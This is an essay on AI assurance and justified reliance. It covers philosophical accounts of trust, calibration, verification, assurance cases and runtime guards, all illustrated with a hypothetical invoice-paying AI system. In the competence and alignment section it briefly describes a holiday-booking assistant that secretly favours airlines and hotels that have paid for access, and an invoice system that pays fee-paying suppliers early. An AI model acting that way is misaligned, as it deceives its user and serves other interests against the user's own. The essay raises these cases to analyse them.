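# Assurance, Verification and Justified Reliance on AI Systems as Tools or Agents

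## Reliance, trust and assurance

AI assurance is the work of producing and presenting evidence that gives people justified confidence in how an AI system will behave. The need for it has grown as people let such systems drive cars, write code and pay bills without checking each step. Its methods come mostly from safety engineering, and some of its central ideas come from philosophy, where philosophers have long discussed what it is to depend on someone or something and when it is reasonable to do so.

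A hypothetical small firm lets an AI system handle its invoices. The system reads each invoice, works out whether the firm owes the money, and instructs the bank to pay. It makes about 200 payments a day, averaging $1,000, and only those above $5,000 need the owner's approval. A payment counts as wrong if it goes to the wrong party, is for the wrong amount, or was not owed. The firm will tolerate one wrong payment in 10,000, which is about five in a year of 250 working days. If those five are of average size and the firm recovers none of the money, it loses $5,000 a year out of about $50 million paid.

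### Reliance and trust

The owner of this firm relies on the system. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2026) takes its definition of reliance from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will behave in a certain way. The philosopher Richard Holton observed in 1994 that people can rely on something happening without believing that it will, so long as they plan around the supposition. The owner may have no settled opinion of the software and still leave $200,000 a day to it. But reliance does involve going without a guard against failure. An owner who reads every invoice before the money leaves is hardly relying on the system, while one who looks over the bank statement once a month relies on it for the weeks between.

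*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how philosophers commonly treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" but disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier, whose *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) set the terms of the modern discussion, thought it was good will. She gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. Had Kant slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Reliance can also continue after trust is lost. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, customers may keep buying there because they count on the new security guards or on the shopkeeper's interest in profit.

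It is doubtful that good will distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting any particular good will. Holton gave the converse example of a confidence trickster who relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. He proposed that to trust people is to rely on them while being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. Katherine Hawley argued that commitment is what makes such a feeling appropriate. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and you eat the leftovers. If the leftovers stop, you go hungry but have no complaint, whereas you might reasonably expect an apology if the two of you had planned to eat together.

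Hawley's version fits the invoice case well. A human bookkeeper who took the job would have committed to paying only what the firm owes, whatever the bookkeeper felt about the owner. If the bookkeeper then paid a friend's fake invoice, the owner would have grounds to feel betrayed, in addition to losing the money.

### Whether people can trust a machine

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that nobody can trust AI in that sense. Ryan was criticising a European Commission expert group that wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. The argument starts from five features of trust between people: the person who trusts has confidence in the other, believes the other is competent, is vulnerable to what the other does, may feel betrayed, and (on most accounts) expects the other to act from a certain kind of motive. The owner's relation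 to the invoice system has the first three features, but Ryan denies that it can have the last two.

Ryan considers three accounts of trust and concludes that we can rely on AI but not trust it. On a "rational" account, trusting someone is just predicting that they will perform, whatever their motive. AI meets this standard, but Ryan thinks the standard is too weak. Female staff can rely on an employer who treats them decently only because he fears the law, yet it would be odd to say that they trust him. On an "affective" account, the one we trust must be moved by the thought that we are counting on them, and a machine that feels nothing cannot be moved. On a "normative" account, the one we trust must be someone who can fairly be blamed, and Ryan holds that AI cannot be responsible for what it does.

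Of these last two steps, the claim about blame is more open to dispute than the claim about feeling. Ryan confines the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for limited tasks, but the claim about feeling does not obviously depend on that, since a system could become competent at many more tasks without coming to care about any of them. The claim about blame, however, will be rejected by anyone who thinks that an AI system can have commitments. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp have argued that an artefact's functions give it norms that it is, in a sense, obliged to meet. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses their account and expresses doubt that a mere tool can have the kind of commitments or obligations that trustworthiness needs. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which rules out machinery but leaves room for an artificial agent. So whether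 people can trust an AI system depends in part on whether it is a tool or an agent, which the argument about trust cannot settle by itself.

Another reply is that trust was never only about agents. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), Nguyen describes a form of trust that consists in relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. Climbers trust a rope this way, and most people trust the ground. Nguyen holds that we can even feel betrayed by such things, much as we feel betrayed by a failing memory or shaky hands, because we had made them part of our own functioning. But Nguyen does not think that a rope deserves moral criticism, and presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside the kind that Baier and Hawley describe. Nguyen and Ryan could therefore agree that the owner has no grounds for reproaching the software.

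Nguyen's sense of trust does matter in practice, though. An owner might stop reviewing payments because the reviews cost more than they save, but remain ready to reconsider if the costs or savings change. Another owner might stop reviewing payments and, after some months, stop questioning the system at all. Both rely on the system, but only the second trusts it in Nguyen's sense and will be slower to notice when something has changed.

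Goldberg would say that any sense of betrayal here is directed at the people who made the product. Nguyen answers that a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know its history, and that the manufacturer's intentions are irrelevant. An invoice system may also have a history that its vendor has never seen, in the firm's supplier records and corrections.

Ferrario finds the dispute close to endless and proposes to start from reliance. Trust then measures how efficiently someone relies on a system. It is high when they rarely need to monitor the system or have strong confidence in it. This is a reasonable way to study people at work, but it leaves out the possibility of betrayal, which was the reason for separating trust from reliance. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) warns, as Ryan does, that calling a system trustworthy moves trust from people to artefacts and can obscure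 those people's responsibility. An owner who says "I trust the payment system" does no harm, as long as nobody concludes that the system has taken over the vendor's duties.

### Calibrated reliance

Engineers mean less by "trust" than the philosophers do. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, defines it as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals where there is uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition does not involve betrayal and is closer to what the philosophers call confidence.

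Lee and See add a clear separation between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. Operators who trust a machine may still leave it switched off because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Conversely, a business owner whose bookkeeper has just resigned may let software pay every bill while suspecting that it is not much good. Counting the payments that go out unchecked is therefore a better way to find out how far a firm relies on its system than asking the owner how much they trust it.

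Over-reliance is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and under-reliance is relying on it less than its performance warrants. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

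The owner of the invoice system can rely on it too much or too little. Suppose the system gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, ten times the rate the firm tolerates. An owner who has stopped checking is over-relying on it and lets through about 50 wrong payments a year. If the system instead gets one in 100,000 wrong, an owner who still reads all 200 invoices a day, at a minute each, spends more than three hours daily to catch one error every two years.

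Lee and See call confidence in a system well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They add two finer requirements, resolution and specificity. Resolution requires, for example, that the owner's confidence fall a good deal if an update makes the software ten times worse. Specificity means having different levels of confidence in different functions. If the system matches invoices to orders almost perfectly but is poor at spotting a forged change of bank details, the owner should check only the changes of bank details.

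An owner could also be well calibrated by luck, if they stopped checking a very good system because its screens looked professional. Ferrario asks for reliance based on a system's objective capabilities. What would justify such reliance is a separate question, but the answer clearly requires evidence about the system, which assurance is meant to produce.

### Verification, validation and assurance

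Verification and validation supply much of the evidence. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. Validation means showing that the specification captures what people need. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, repeats the usual slogans that verification is about building the thing right and validation is about building the right thing.

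Suppose the invoice system is specified to pay each invoice once, in the amount shown, to the account printed on it, provided that the invoice matches an order and a delivery record. Engineers could verify the system by proof, by analysis, or by testing it on thousands of invoices, and it might pass every time. Then a fraudster intercepts a genuine invoice and changes the account number. The invoice still matches the order and the delivery record, so the system pays the fraudster, as specified. Verification could not have caught the problem, because the system followed the rule. Validation might have caught it if someone had asked the owner what the rule was for.

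The obvious fix, an instruction to hold anything suspicious, would leave it unclear what counts as passing a test, because "suspicious" has no exact meaning. Dstl describes this as a general difficulty with autonomous systems. Because these systems must handle unforeseen situations, their requirements tend to be vague, and detailed test results are harder to combine into a conclusion about the whole system than they are for conventional software.

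Assurance includes verification and validation but is broader than both. It uses evidence about both the finished system and how the developers built it, organised into an argument often called an assurance case. The evidence should include serious attempts to make the system fail, for instance by sending it forged invoices. If those attempts find no faults, Dstl advises suspecting that the testing was not thorough enough.

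How much assurance is enough depends on the risk and on how many people bear it. Five wrong payments a year may be a nuisance to one firm. But a vendor that sold the same system to 10,000 such firms would be responsible for 50,000 wrong payments a year, even if each firm found its own five tolerable.

Assurance gives grounds for confidence, not a guarantee. Dstl distinguishes it from "ensurance", its name for a promise that something is so, and from insurance, which pays out after a loss but does not make the loss less likely. Even when the grounds for confidence are good, the next payment can be wrong, because the evidence comes from invoices that people have already seen or imagined, and tomorrow's may differ. The firm's own target also allows for errors. If errors are independent, a system with an error rate of exactly one payment in 10,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance of making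 at least one wrong payment in a year.

### A calculator or a bookkeeper

Suppose now that the specification fits the firm's needs, strong evidence supports an error rate below one in 10,000, and nobody has found a serious reason to doubt either. Is the owner using the system as a tool, like a calculator, or delegating to it as an agent, like a bookkeeper?

The system is dependable in the way a calculator is, and people who use a calculator do not think they have handed the sum to someone else. But the system does a bookkeeper's job. Baier models trust on entrusting, in which one person leaves something of value in another's care, with some discretion over how to look after it. A bookkeeper uses such discretion to judge whether an odd invoice is a clerical error or a fraud. The software also sorts odd invoices into those it pays and those it holds, but whether that makes it an agent depends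 on what agency requires.

The answer might matter once a payment goes wrong, for example if the system sends $4,800 to a fraudster. If a calculator had caused the loss, people would hold responsible whoever used it carelessly or made it badly. A bookkeeper who made the same mistake would owe the owner an explanation and might personally deserve blame. It is less clear who is responsible when the software makes the mistake. Andreas Matthias has argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that companies should not escape responsibility just because their products behave in ways they did not design. Dstl, writing for practitioners, accepts that moral and legal responsibility become harder to trace when a person merely oversees a system and never intended the harm.

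Liability, the legal duty to compensate for a loss, raises a similar problem but has its own rules. Excellent evidence may make both harder to assign. An owner with strong grounds for relying on the system was not careless to do so, and the vendor who supplied those grounds may not have been careless either, but the firm has still lost $4,800.

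## What makes reliance on an AI system justified

Justified reliance on an AI system seems to require that the system is dependable enough and that the person relying on it has adequate grounds for thinking so. An owner who stops checking a very good invoice system because its screens look professional lacks such grounds and is merely lucky that the system is good. It is less clear what could count as adequate grounds when nobody can follow how the system reaches its results.

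### Reliability without transparency

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything relevant to whether its results are right. Large neural networks are opaque in this sense even to their developers. Durán and Pozzi describe two opposing ways of establishing that an AI system is reliable. One is to make the system transparent, and the other, computational reliabilism, is to accept that it is opaque and use other evidence of its reliability.

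Juan Durán and Nico Formanek set out computational reliabilism for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They adapted it from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even without knowing any optics. Likewise, Durán and Formanek hold that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process, even if nobody can trace the steps. Durán later extended the theory to some forms of machine learning.

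Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking how much results change when inputs or assumptions change), a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The vendor could gather nearly all of this evidence for the invoice system without looking inside the network, by testing the system against its specification, varying the layout and scan quality of the invoices, collecting error records from other firms, and consulting people who investigate payment fraud.

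Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of this but think it is not enough to guide action. A process can be reliable without anyone knowing it, and an owner deciding whether to stop checking has only their own evidence. Durán and Formanek do ask people to give reasons for thinking a process reliable but, according to Schmidt and Blatt, say too little about who can have such reasons and how.

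Part of the complaint is that the process leading to a belief includes the believer. Schmidt and Blatt discuss KIARA, a research project developing a rescue robot that police might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot's screen may label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may treat the label as certain, while one who knows the software's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. Most of the invoice system's payments go out without anyone forming a belief about them, so for those payments the software's error rate matters most. But when the system holds an odd invoice and shows the owner a risk score, how the owner reads the score affects how often the firm pays wrongly.

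Most users also cannot assess the four kinds of evidence. A police officer cannot judge a verification report, and may not know which experts to believe. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that users usually need certifiers, institutions that assess systems against acknowledged standards under the scrutiny of outside experts. Developers would have to give certifiers a "construction model", which describes a system's main components and how they interact, along with the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This approach therefore still requires some transparency, though to the certifier and not the user. Certifiers should also assess users' training. KIARA's radiation map, for example, is designed for radiation from solid objects, and an officer who does not know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory.

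The owner now needs grounds for trusting the certifier, but these are easier to get. The owner can find out whether the certifier is independent of the vendor and whether it has ever refused a certificate. A more serious limitation is that a certificate describes typical use, and the owner's suppliers may not be typical.

### Confidence in systems nobody can explain

A system's past successes are inductive evidence for relying on it, but philosophers disagree about whether induction is enough when nobody can explain the system. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explainability is not necessary for any kind of trust appropriate for AI. To trust someone to act out of good will or moral commitment, we need to understand why they act. But Baron thinks today's AI systems lack the minds for either, so trusting them in that way would be a mistake no matter how well we could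 explain them. That leaves reliance and more modest forms of trust, such as Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, and evidence of good performance can justify both.

In an interview on the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone (*AI, reliability and trust*, 2025), Baron imagines someone in a field finding an alien device that suggests recipes. If the recipes suit the finder's tastes for long enough, it seems reasonable to rely on the device, even if nobody could explain how it works, even in principle. Baron's more practical example is medical diagnosis. Researchers can compare a system's diagnoses with the diseases that patients turn out to have, and repeat the comparison in other countries, without knowing how the system works.

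Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies such systems as appropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, answers that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. But others share Fan's doubts. Koskinen (2023) calls scientists' reliance on opaque AI "blind", and thinks it conflicts with the idea that scientists manage their dependence on one another through institutions and trust between responsible people. Duede (2022) denies that "brute inductive considerations" can ground reliance on deep learning models. Peters (2024) disagrees with Koskinen in *Living with Uncertainty*, pointing out that induction carries a risk of error in entirely human science too.

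Peters is right that uncertainty is not unique to AI, though it may be greater there. But Baron seems right that reliance can be justified without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that was not unreasonable. The recipe device also shows what an explanation would add. If the finder develops a nut allergy, years of good dinners are little evidence that the device will adjust, whereas someone who understood the device might know whether it would. Baron accepts that explanations make reliance easier, and that a society might choose to require them despite some loss of efficiency.

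### Which error rate applies

An error rate describes a class of cases, and whoever uses the rate has to choose the class. Suppose the invoice system made 50,000 payments last year and got five wrong, which is one in 10,000. Suppose also that 250 of those payments followed a change in the supplier's bank details, and that four of the five errors were among them, which is an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Tomorrow the system will pay $1,000 to a supplier that has just changed its bank. That payment belongs to both classes, but the error rate for payments after a change is 160 times the rate for all payments.

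Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The narrower class is clearly better here, but if the owner keeps narrowing it, too few cases will remain to yield a rate. The firm may never have paid an overseas supplier after a bank change, on a Friday, from an invoice in Portuguese. Broad classes contain plenty of cases, but many are irrelevant. Duede considers the past reliability of deep learning in general as a possible ground for reliance, but the owner would learn almost nothing about invoices from such a broad class.

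Computational reliabilism faces the same difficulty, because it has to specify which process must be reliable. That process could be the software as the vendor tested it, the software with this firm's supplier records, or the software together with the clerk who reviews what it holds. Each may have a different error rate. An update can also change the process without changing the product's name or screens, and the earlier reliability record may then belong to a process that no longer exists.

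No formula picks out the right class. A sensible approach is to divide cases by features that there is reason to think affect errors, and to stop when too few cases remain. Changes to bank details deserve their own class because fraudsters exploit them, but there is no reason to separate out Friday payments unless someone finds that more goes wrong on Fridays. These judgements require some understanding of how payments go wrong, so induction is never quite "brute" in practice. People can often explain the task and its hazards, which is the explanation needed here, without being able to explain the network.

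Fraud makes the choice harder still, because someone who discovers that the system accepts a certain kind of forgery will send more, and last year's rate will no longer apply. Schmidt and Blatt accept that adversarial attacks weaken all four of Durán and Formanek's sources of evidence, and that people may have to keep repeating and widening the robustness analysis for as long as they use the system.

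### Competence and alignment

An error rate also covers only what someone has decided to count as an error. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024), a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, argues that justified trust in an AI assistant depends on both competence and alignment. A competent assistant can do what it is supposed to do, and an aligned one fits its user's values and interests. The paper applies both conditions to developers too, who need the skill to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to do so.

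Competence can fail without any failure of alignment, as when an invoice system built entirely in the firm's interest reads a smudged 1 as a 7. Alignment can also fail on its own. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who believes that an assistant books holidays to suit the user's preferences, when by design it tends to choose airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The assistant is misaligned even if it makes every booking correctly.

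Something similar could happen with invoices if the vendor took fees from suppliers who want their money early, and the system paid those suppliers at once instead of after the 30 days that the firm is allowed. The firm would owe each of these payments, and each would go to the right party for the right amount, so none would count towards the error rate. If a tenth of the $50 million that the firm pays each year went out 30 days early, then at 5 per cent interest the firm would forgo about $20,000 a year, four times what it expects to lose from the errors it tolerates.

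The distinction is less clear when nobody intended the failure. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant whose advice sounds convincing but is unsafe because it was trained on an internet forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses. They treat this as accidental misalignment, though it could equally be called incompetence. Doctors who tested the assistant's advice would probably discover the problem, but testing whether the holiday assistant's bookings go through would not expose its bias. Someone would have to compare its choices with those of a disinterested travel agent, or find out where the developer's income comes from. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence about the developer's practices and outside oversight as well as the assistant's design, though they regard such evidence as a signal of trustworthiness rather than proof.

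### From a supported claim to a justified action

A system that is reliable overall may still have poor grounds for a particular action. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) defines mathematically when an AI system may rely on a message and act on it. The title comes from René Magritte's painting of a pipe, which is not itself a pipe. Similarly, a message that a form is ready does not guarantee that the form is ready or that the system has permission to send it.

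In the main example, Oma is renewing a UK passport with the help of an AI agent. Oma chooses the renewal route, the software checks the photograph and the form, Oma confirms the draft, and the system marks it ready. Then Oma edits a required field. The message recording the successful check is still in the agent's context (the material it works from) and is still true of the earlier draft, but it does not justify acting on the new one.

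Alglave and Cousot first define a reliable claim. The system must assert the claim in a message, and that message must be available in the context with no contrary message. Accepted knowledge of the subject, such as the passport rules, must support the claim. The sources that the system has selected must also support that specific claim, not just a similar one. At each of these levels, there must be support for the claim and none for its negation, so a claim fails if the evidence conflicts or if there is no evidence either way.

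The requirement of specific support matters because software often discards detail. Suppose Oma's app reduces two passport scans, one clear and one blurred, to the same thumbnail. The thumbnail shows that a scan arrived, but not whether its digits are legible. Alglave and Cousot show how to work out which details an application can safely merge, given the claims it needs to get right.

A reliable claim does not justify an action by itself. The evidence must also be current, the system must have the necessary authority, and the policy must permit the proposed change. After Oma's edit, the system must not mark the new draft ready, because the form check concerned the old draft and Oma has not confirmed the new one. Similarly, if the invoice system verified a supplier's account number on Monday and the supplier closed the account on Tuesday, the system cannot rely on that check to pay on Wednesday.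 If a $6,000 invoice matches an order and a delivery record, the firm may clearly owe the money, but the system still needs the owner's approval to pay because the amount is above $5,000.

These tests apply to each output separately. In one version of the example, a neural network working from a single context may report either that the first draft is ready or that the second draft is ready. The evidence supports only the report about the first draft, so the system should accept that report and reject the other, regardless of how reliable the network has been in general.

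A runtime guard is software that applies such tests to each action before the system carries it out. A guard is sound if it accepts only actions that pass the tests, and exact if it also accepts every action that passes. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a guard that blocks everything is sound. Alglave and Cousot prove that an exact guard is possible only if the guard can distinguish the situations in which an action passes from those in which it fails. If it can't, the best sound guard accepts an action only when the action would pass in every situation consistent with what the guard observes, so it blocks some actions that pass the tests.

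Suppose Oma edits the form just before the system marks it ready, and nothing records the edit. A guard that receives only the output of the readiness service cannot distinguish this from a case with no edit. It must accept both or reject both, and further computation on the same records will not help. A service that detects edits would solve the problem. Similarly, in the invoice system, a genuine letter announcing new bank details may look exactly like a good forgery. A sound guard delays honest suppliers because it has to hold both letters until someone gets new information, for instance by calling the supplier on a number the firm already had.

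Alglave and Cousot's guarantee depends on the domain knowledge, interpretation of messages, policy, and set of possible situations that the application's builders supply. The set must include every situation that could occur. If the builders forget that bank letters can be forged, the guard may pass a forgery even though the theorem is correct. This is another example of the gap between verification and validation, because a proof about the guard does not show that the builders' inputs are right.

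### When checking pays

Schmidt and Blatt use a well-known pair of cases to show how the stakes can affect whether a belief is justified. A driver who wants to deposit a cheque sees long queues at the bank on a Friday, remembers that it opens on Saturdays, and goes home. If missing the deposit would mean only a small fine, we may say the driver knows that the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, we may say the driver does not know and ought to check. Some philosophers infer that knowledge itself depends on the stakes, a view called pragmatic encroachment, which others reject. Schmidt and Blatt argue that if this view is right, a process must produce true beliefs at a higher rate to count as reliable when more is at stake. Even if the view is wrong and the driver knows equally well in both cases, there is more reason to check when a mistake would do more harm.

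A short calculation makes this precise. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the cost of a check, and *d* the probability that the check catches the error. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the firm pays *c* and still expects to lose (1 − *d*)*pL*. Checking therefore pays when

*c* < *d* × *p* × *L*

Suppose an employee costs $30 an hour, so a one-minute reading costs 50 cents. Suppose also that a reading catches nine errors in ten, but only one in 50 when the bank details have changed, because most of those errors are good forgeries. A ten-minute phone call to the supplier costs $5 and catches nine forgeries in ten.

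| Payment | Check | *p* | *d* | *c* | *d* × *p* × *L* | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 invoice | Reading | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | $0.50 | $0.09 | No |
| $1 million transfer | Reading | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | $0.50 | $90 | Yes |
| $1,000 after a bank change | Reading | 1.6% | 0.02 | $0.50 | $0.32 | No |
| $1,000 after a bank change | Phone call | 1.6% | 0.9 | $5 | $14.40 | Yes |

With the same system and the same evidence, an owner is thus justified in letting a $1,000 invoice through unread, but not a $1 million transfer. At an error rate of one in 10,000, reading becomes worth its cost at about $5,600, so the firm's $5,000 approval limit is roughly right. Leaving a $1 million transfer unread would make sense only if the error rate were below about one in 1.8 million. The last two rows show that the kind of check can matter more than whether there is one. Someone who reads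 a forged letter gets little information that the software didn't already have, while the phone call adds new information.

*L* should be higher than the amount of the payment if losing the money would do further harm. A missing $1 million, for example, could close a small firm and put its employees out of work. The cost of a check should also include any delay to genuine payments. Some duties to check do not depend on this calculation, such as a lawyer's duty to check AI-drafted documents before filing them in court.

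The hardest number to obtain is usually *p*, which the firm has to estimate from tests or use. If the true error rate were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, reading a $1,000 invoice would be worth 90 cents, and the owner should go back to reading them. The $1 million transfer needs a check at either rate. The owner therefore needs good evidence about the error rate mainly to decide whether to read the ordinary invoices, which make up nearly all of the system's work.

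## Assurance cases and the confidence they support

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a stated claim about a system in a stated setting. An owner who wants to know how often the invoice system pays wrongly will probably collect different kinds of evidence for such an argument, such as test results, a log of software updates and a fraud investigator's opinion. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted them, as have some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

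### Claims, arguments and evidence

Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is one of the leading methods for building such a case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The argument in a case divides a top-level claim into subclaims, and those into further subclaims if necessary, until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Ideally the argument is deductive, so if all the subclaims are true, the top-level claim must be true. Any remaining doubt then concerns the subclaims.

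For the invoice system, the top-level claim might be that at most one payment in 10,000 will be wrong, as long as the firm keeps receiving the same kinds of invoice. Four subclaims are enough to establish the claim.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most one payment in 20,000 will meet the specification and still be wrong | The owner and a fraud investigator review past errors and known frauds | Fraudsters change the account number on genuine invoices |
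| On invoices like the vendor's test invoices, the system breaks the specification at most once in 20,000 payments | Test results | Engineers tuned the system on the same invoices they tested it with |
| The firm's invoices are like the test invoices | A comparison with last year's invoices | Many of the firm's invoices are handwritten, and none of the test invoices were |
| The firm will keep running the version that the vendor tested | The update log and a term in the contract | The vendor's own supplier changes the underlying model without notice |

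A wrong payment either meets the specification or breaks it. If the subclaim about the specification is true, at most one payment in 20,000 is wrong despite meeting it. If the other three subclaims are also true, at most one in 20,000 breaks it, so at most one in 10,000 is wrong in total.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it. The altered account numbers are a reason to think that a subclaim is false. Because of the tuning, the test is no longer good evidence that the system is as good as the vendor believes, although the system may be that good.

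People can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument, or they can accept it as a residual doubt and record why. Suppose that last year's four errors after a change of bank details were all forgeries that met the specification. That is one payment in 12,500, which is too many for the subclaim about the specification. Suppose the firm then starts phoning suppliers that change their bank, and the calls catch nine forgeries in ten. It should expect to lose 0.4 payments a year to such forgeries, or one in 125,000, so the subclaim now looks safe. The forgeries that the calls miss are a residual doubt, which the owner might accept because they cost only about $400 a year.

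### How doubts add up

Suppose the owner is now 95 per cent confident in each of the four subclaims. If the subclaims are independent, the owner can multiply these figures to find how confident to be that all four are true:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

But the subclaims may well not be independent. A careless vendor might have both run a poor test and kept a poor update log. An owner who doesn't know how the subclaims depend on one another can add up the doubts instead. Four doubts of 5 per cent give a combined doubt of at most 20 per cent, so the owner can be at least 80 per cent confident that all four subclaims are true. Confidence falls as low as 80 per cent only if no two subclaims would ever be false together. If the subclaims are either all true or all false, confidence is 95 per cent. So when every subclaim is necessary, a shared weakness lowers confidence less than several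 separate ones.

Barrett and colleagues compare a safety claim to a weather forecast. A forecaster may predict sun all day, and such forecasts may have been right 95 per cent of the time. That figure measures the reliability of the forecasting and is not part of the forecast. Similarly, the claim in the invoice case is "at most one wrong payment in 10,000", and the owner can be 81 per cent confident in the argument for it. If the argument fails, the error rate might still be acceptable, but the owner no longer has grounds for thinking so.

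This doubt can matter more than the errors the firm knowingly tolerates. Suppose the system makes five wrong payments a year if the argument holds and 50 if it fails. With 81 per cent confidence in the argument, the expected number is about 14 a year, and about nine of those come from the chance that the argument fails.

Barrett and colleagues tried both ways of combining confidence on a seven-component fragment of a case about cyberattacks. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment's overall claim, they needed to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component, whether they multiplied the confidence levels or added the doubts. For a case with 100 necessary components, they would need about 99.95 per cent confidence in each.

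Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can reach such figures for claims about future events, such as what attackers will manage to do with a model. Experts' estimates of these are subjective and hard for others to reproduce. They therefore tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise, but used language models in place of the experts. Others can rerun the procedure and read the reasoning. However, a reproducible estimate can still be inaccurate, and models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. Frontier AI developers also have no equivalent of DO-178C, the established standard for how much assurance aircraft software needs.

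More than one line of support can raise confidence in a claim. If two independent arguments each establish a claim with 80 per cent confidence, the chance that both fail is only 4 per cent. But if the arguments share a weakness, such as reliance on the same flawed test, the second may add nothing.

Even rough numbers can help people decide what to work on. If a stricter contract raised the owner's confidence in the updates subclaim from 95 to 99.9 per cent, overall confidence would rise from 81 to about 86 per cent, and the change would probably take only a lawyer's letter. Barrett and colleagues recommend choosing which defeaters to tackle by how likely they are to prove justified, how much they would damage the case and how much work they would take to resolve.

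### What older safety practice includes

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI share the name of an established method but leave out much of its content. In older practice, engineers start a safety case when they start the design, and they revise it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model, and the argument tends to be that the model is safe because its developers tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines, for instance against bird strikes, but they think an engine is safe mainly because they made careful decisions throughout its development.

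The other main omission is risk management. Safety engineers first identify hazards, then assess and control the risk from each, and decide what level of risk is acceptable. The safety case reports the results. Feakins and colleagues also find that some AI safety cases omit the argument. In one template, developers give evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but do not explain why that evidence would establish it.

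In the invoice example, the owner and vendor would, under older practice, start with the ways the firm could lose money, before they had test results to explain. They might then decide to make it impossible for the software to change a supplier's bank details, which would remove a hazard instead of measuring it. They would also reopen the assurance case after every wrong payment.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can calculate fairly well how a thicker fan blade will behave, while AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. An assurance case for a model therefore has to rely more on testing the finished system than one for an engine would, but it should still include whatever evidence from development exists.

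OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. Reviewing a model at both stages is closer to the older practice than making a single argument at release would be.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A safety case is meant to show that a system is safe, and the people who write it usually work for the company that wants to release the system. They may therefore look harder for evidence in favour than for evidence against. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

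The worry has a precedent in older industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Safety engineers call this kind of box-ticking "paper safety".

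Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is repeating a criticism that safety engineers make of bad safety cases. They see a good safety case as a way to collect evidence about risks, starting at the beginning of development. That seems right, but the Nimrod safety case came from an industry with decades of experience, so knowing the older method evidently doesn't prevent bad safety cases by itself.

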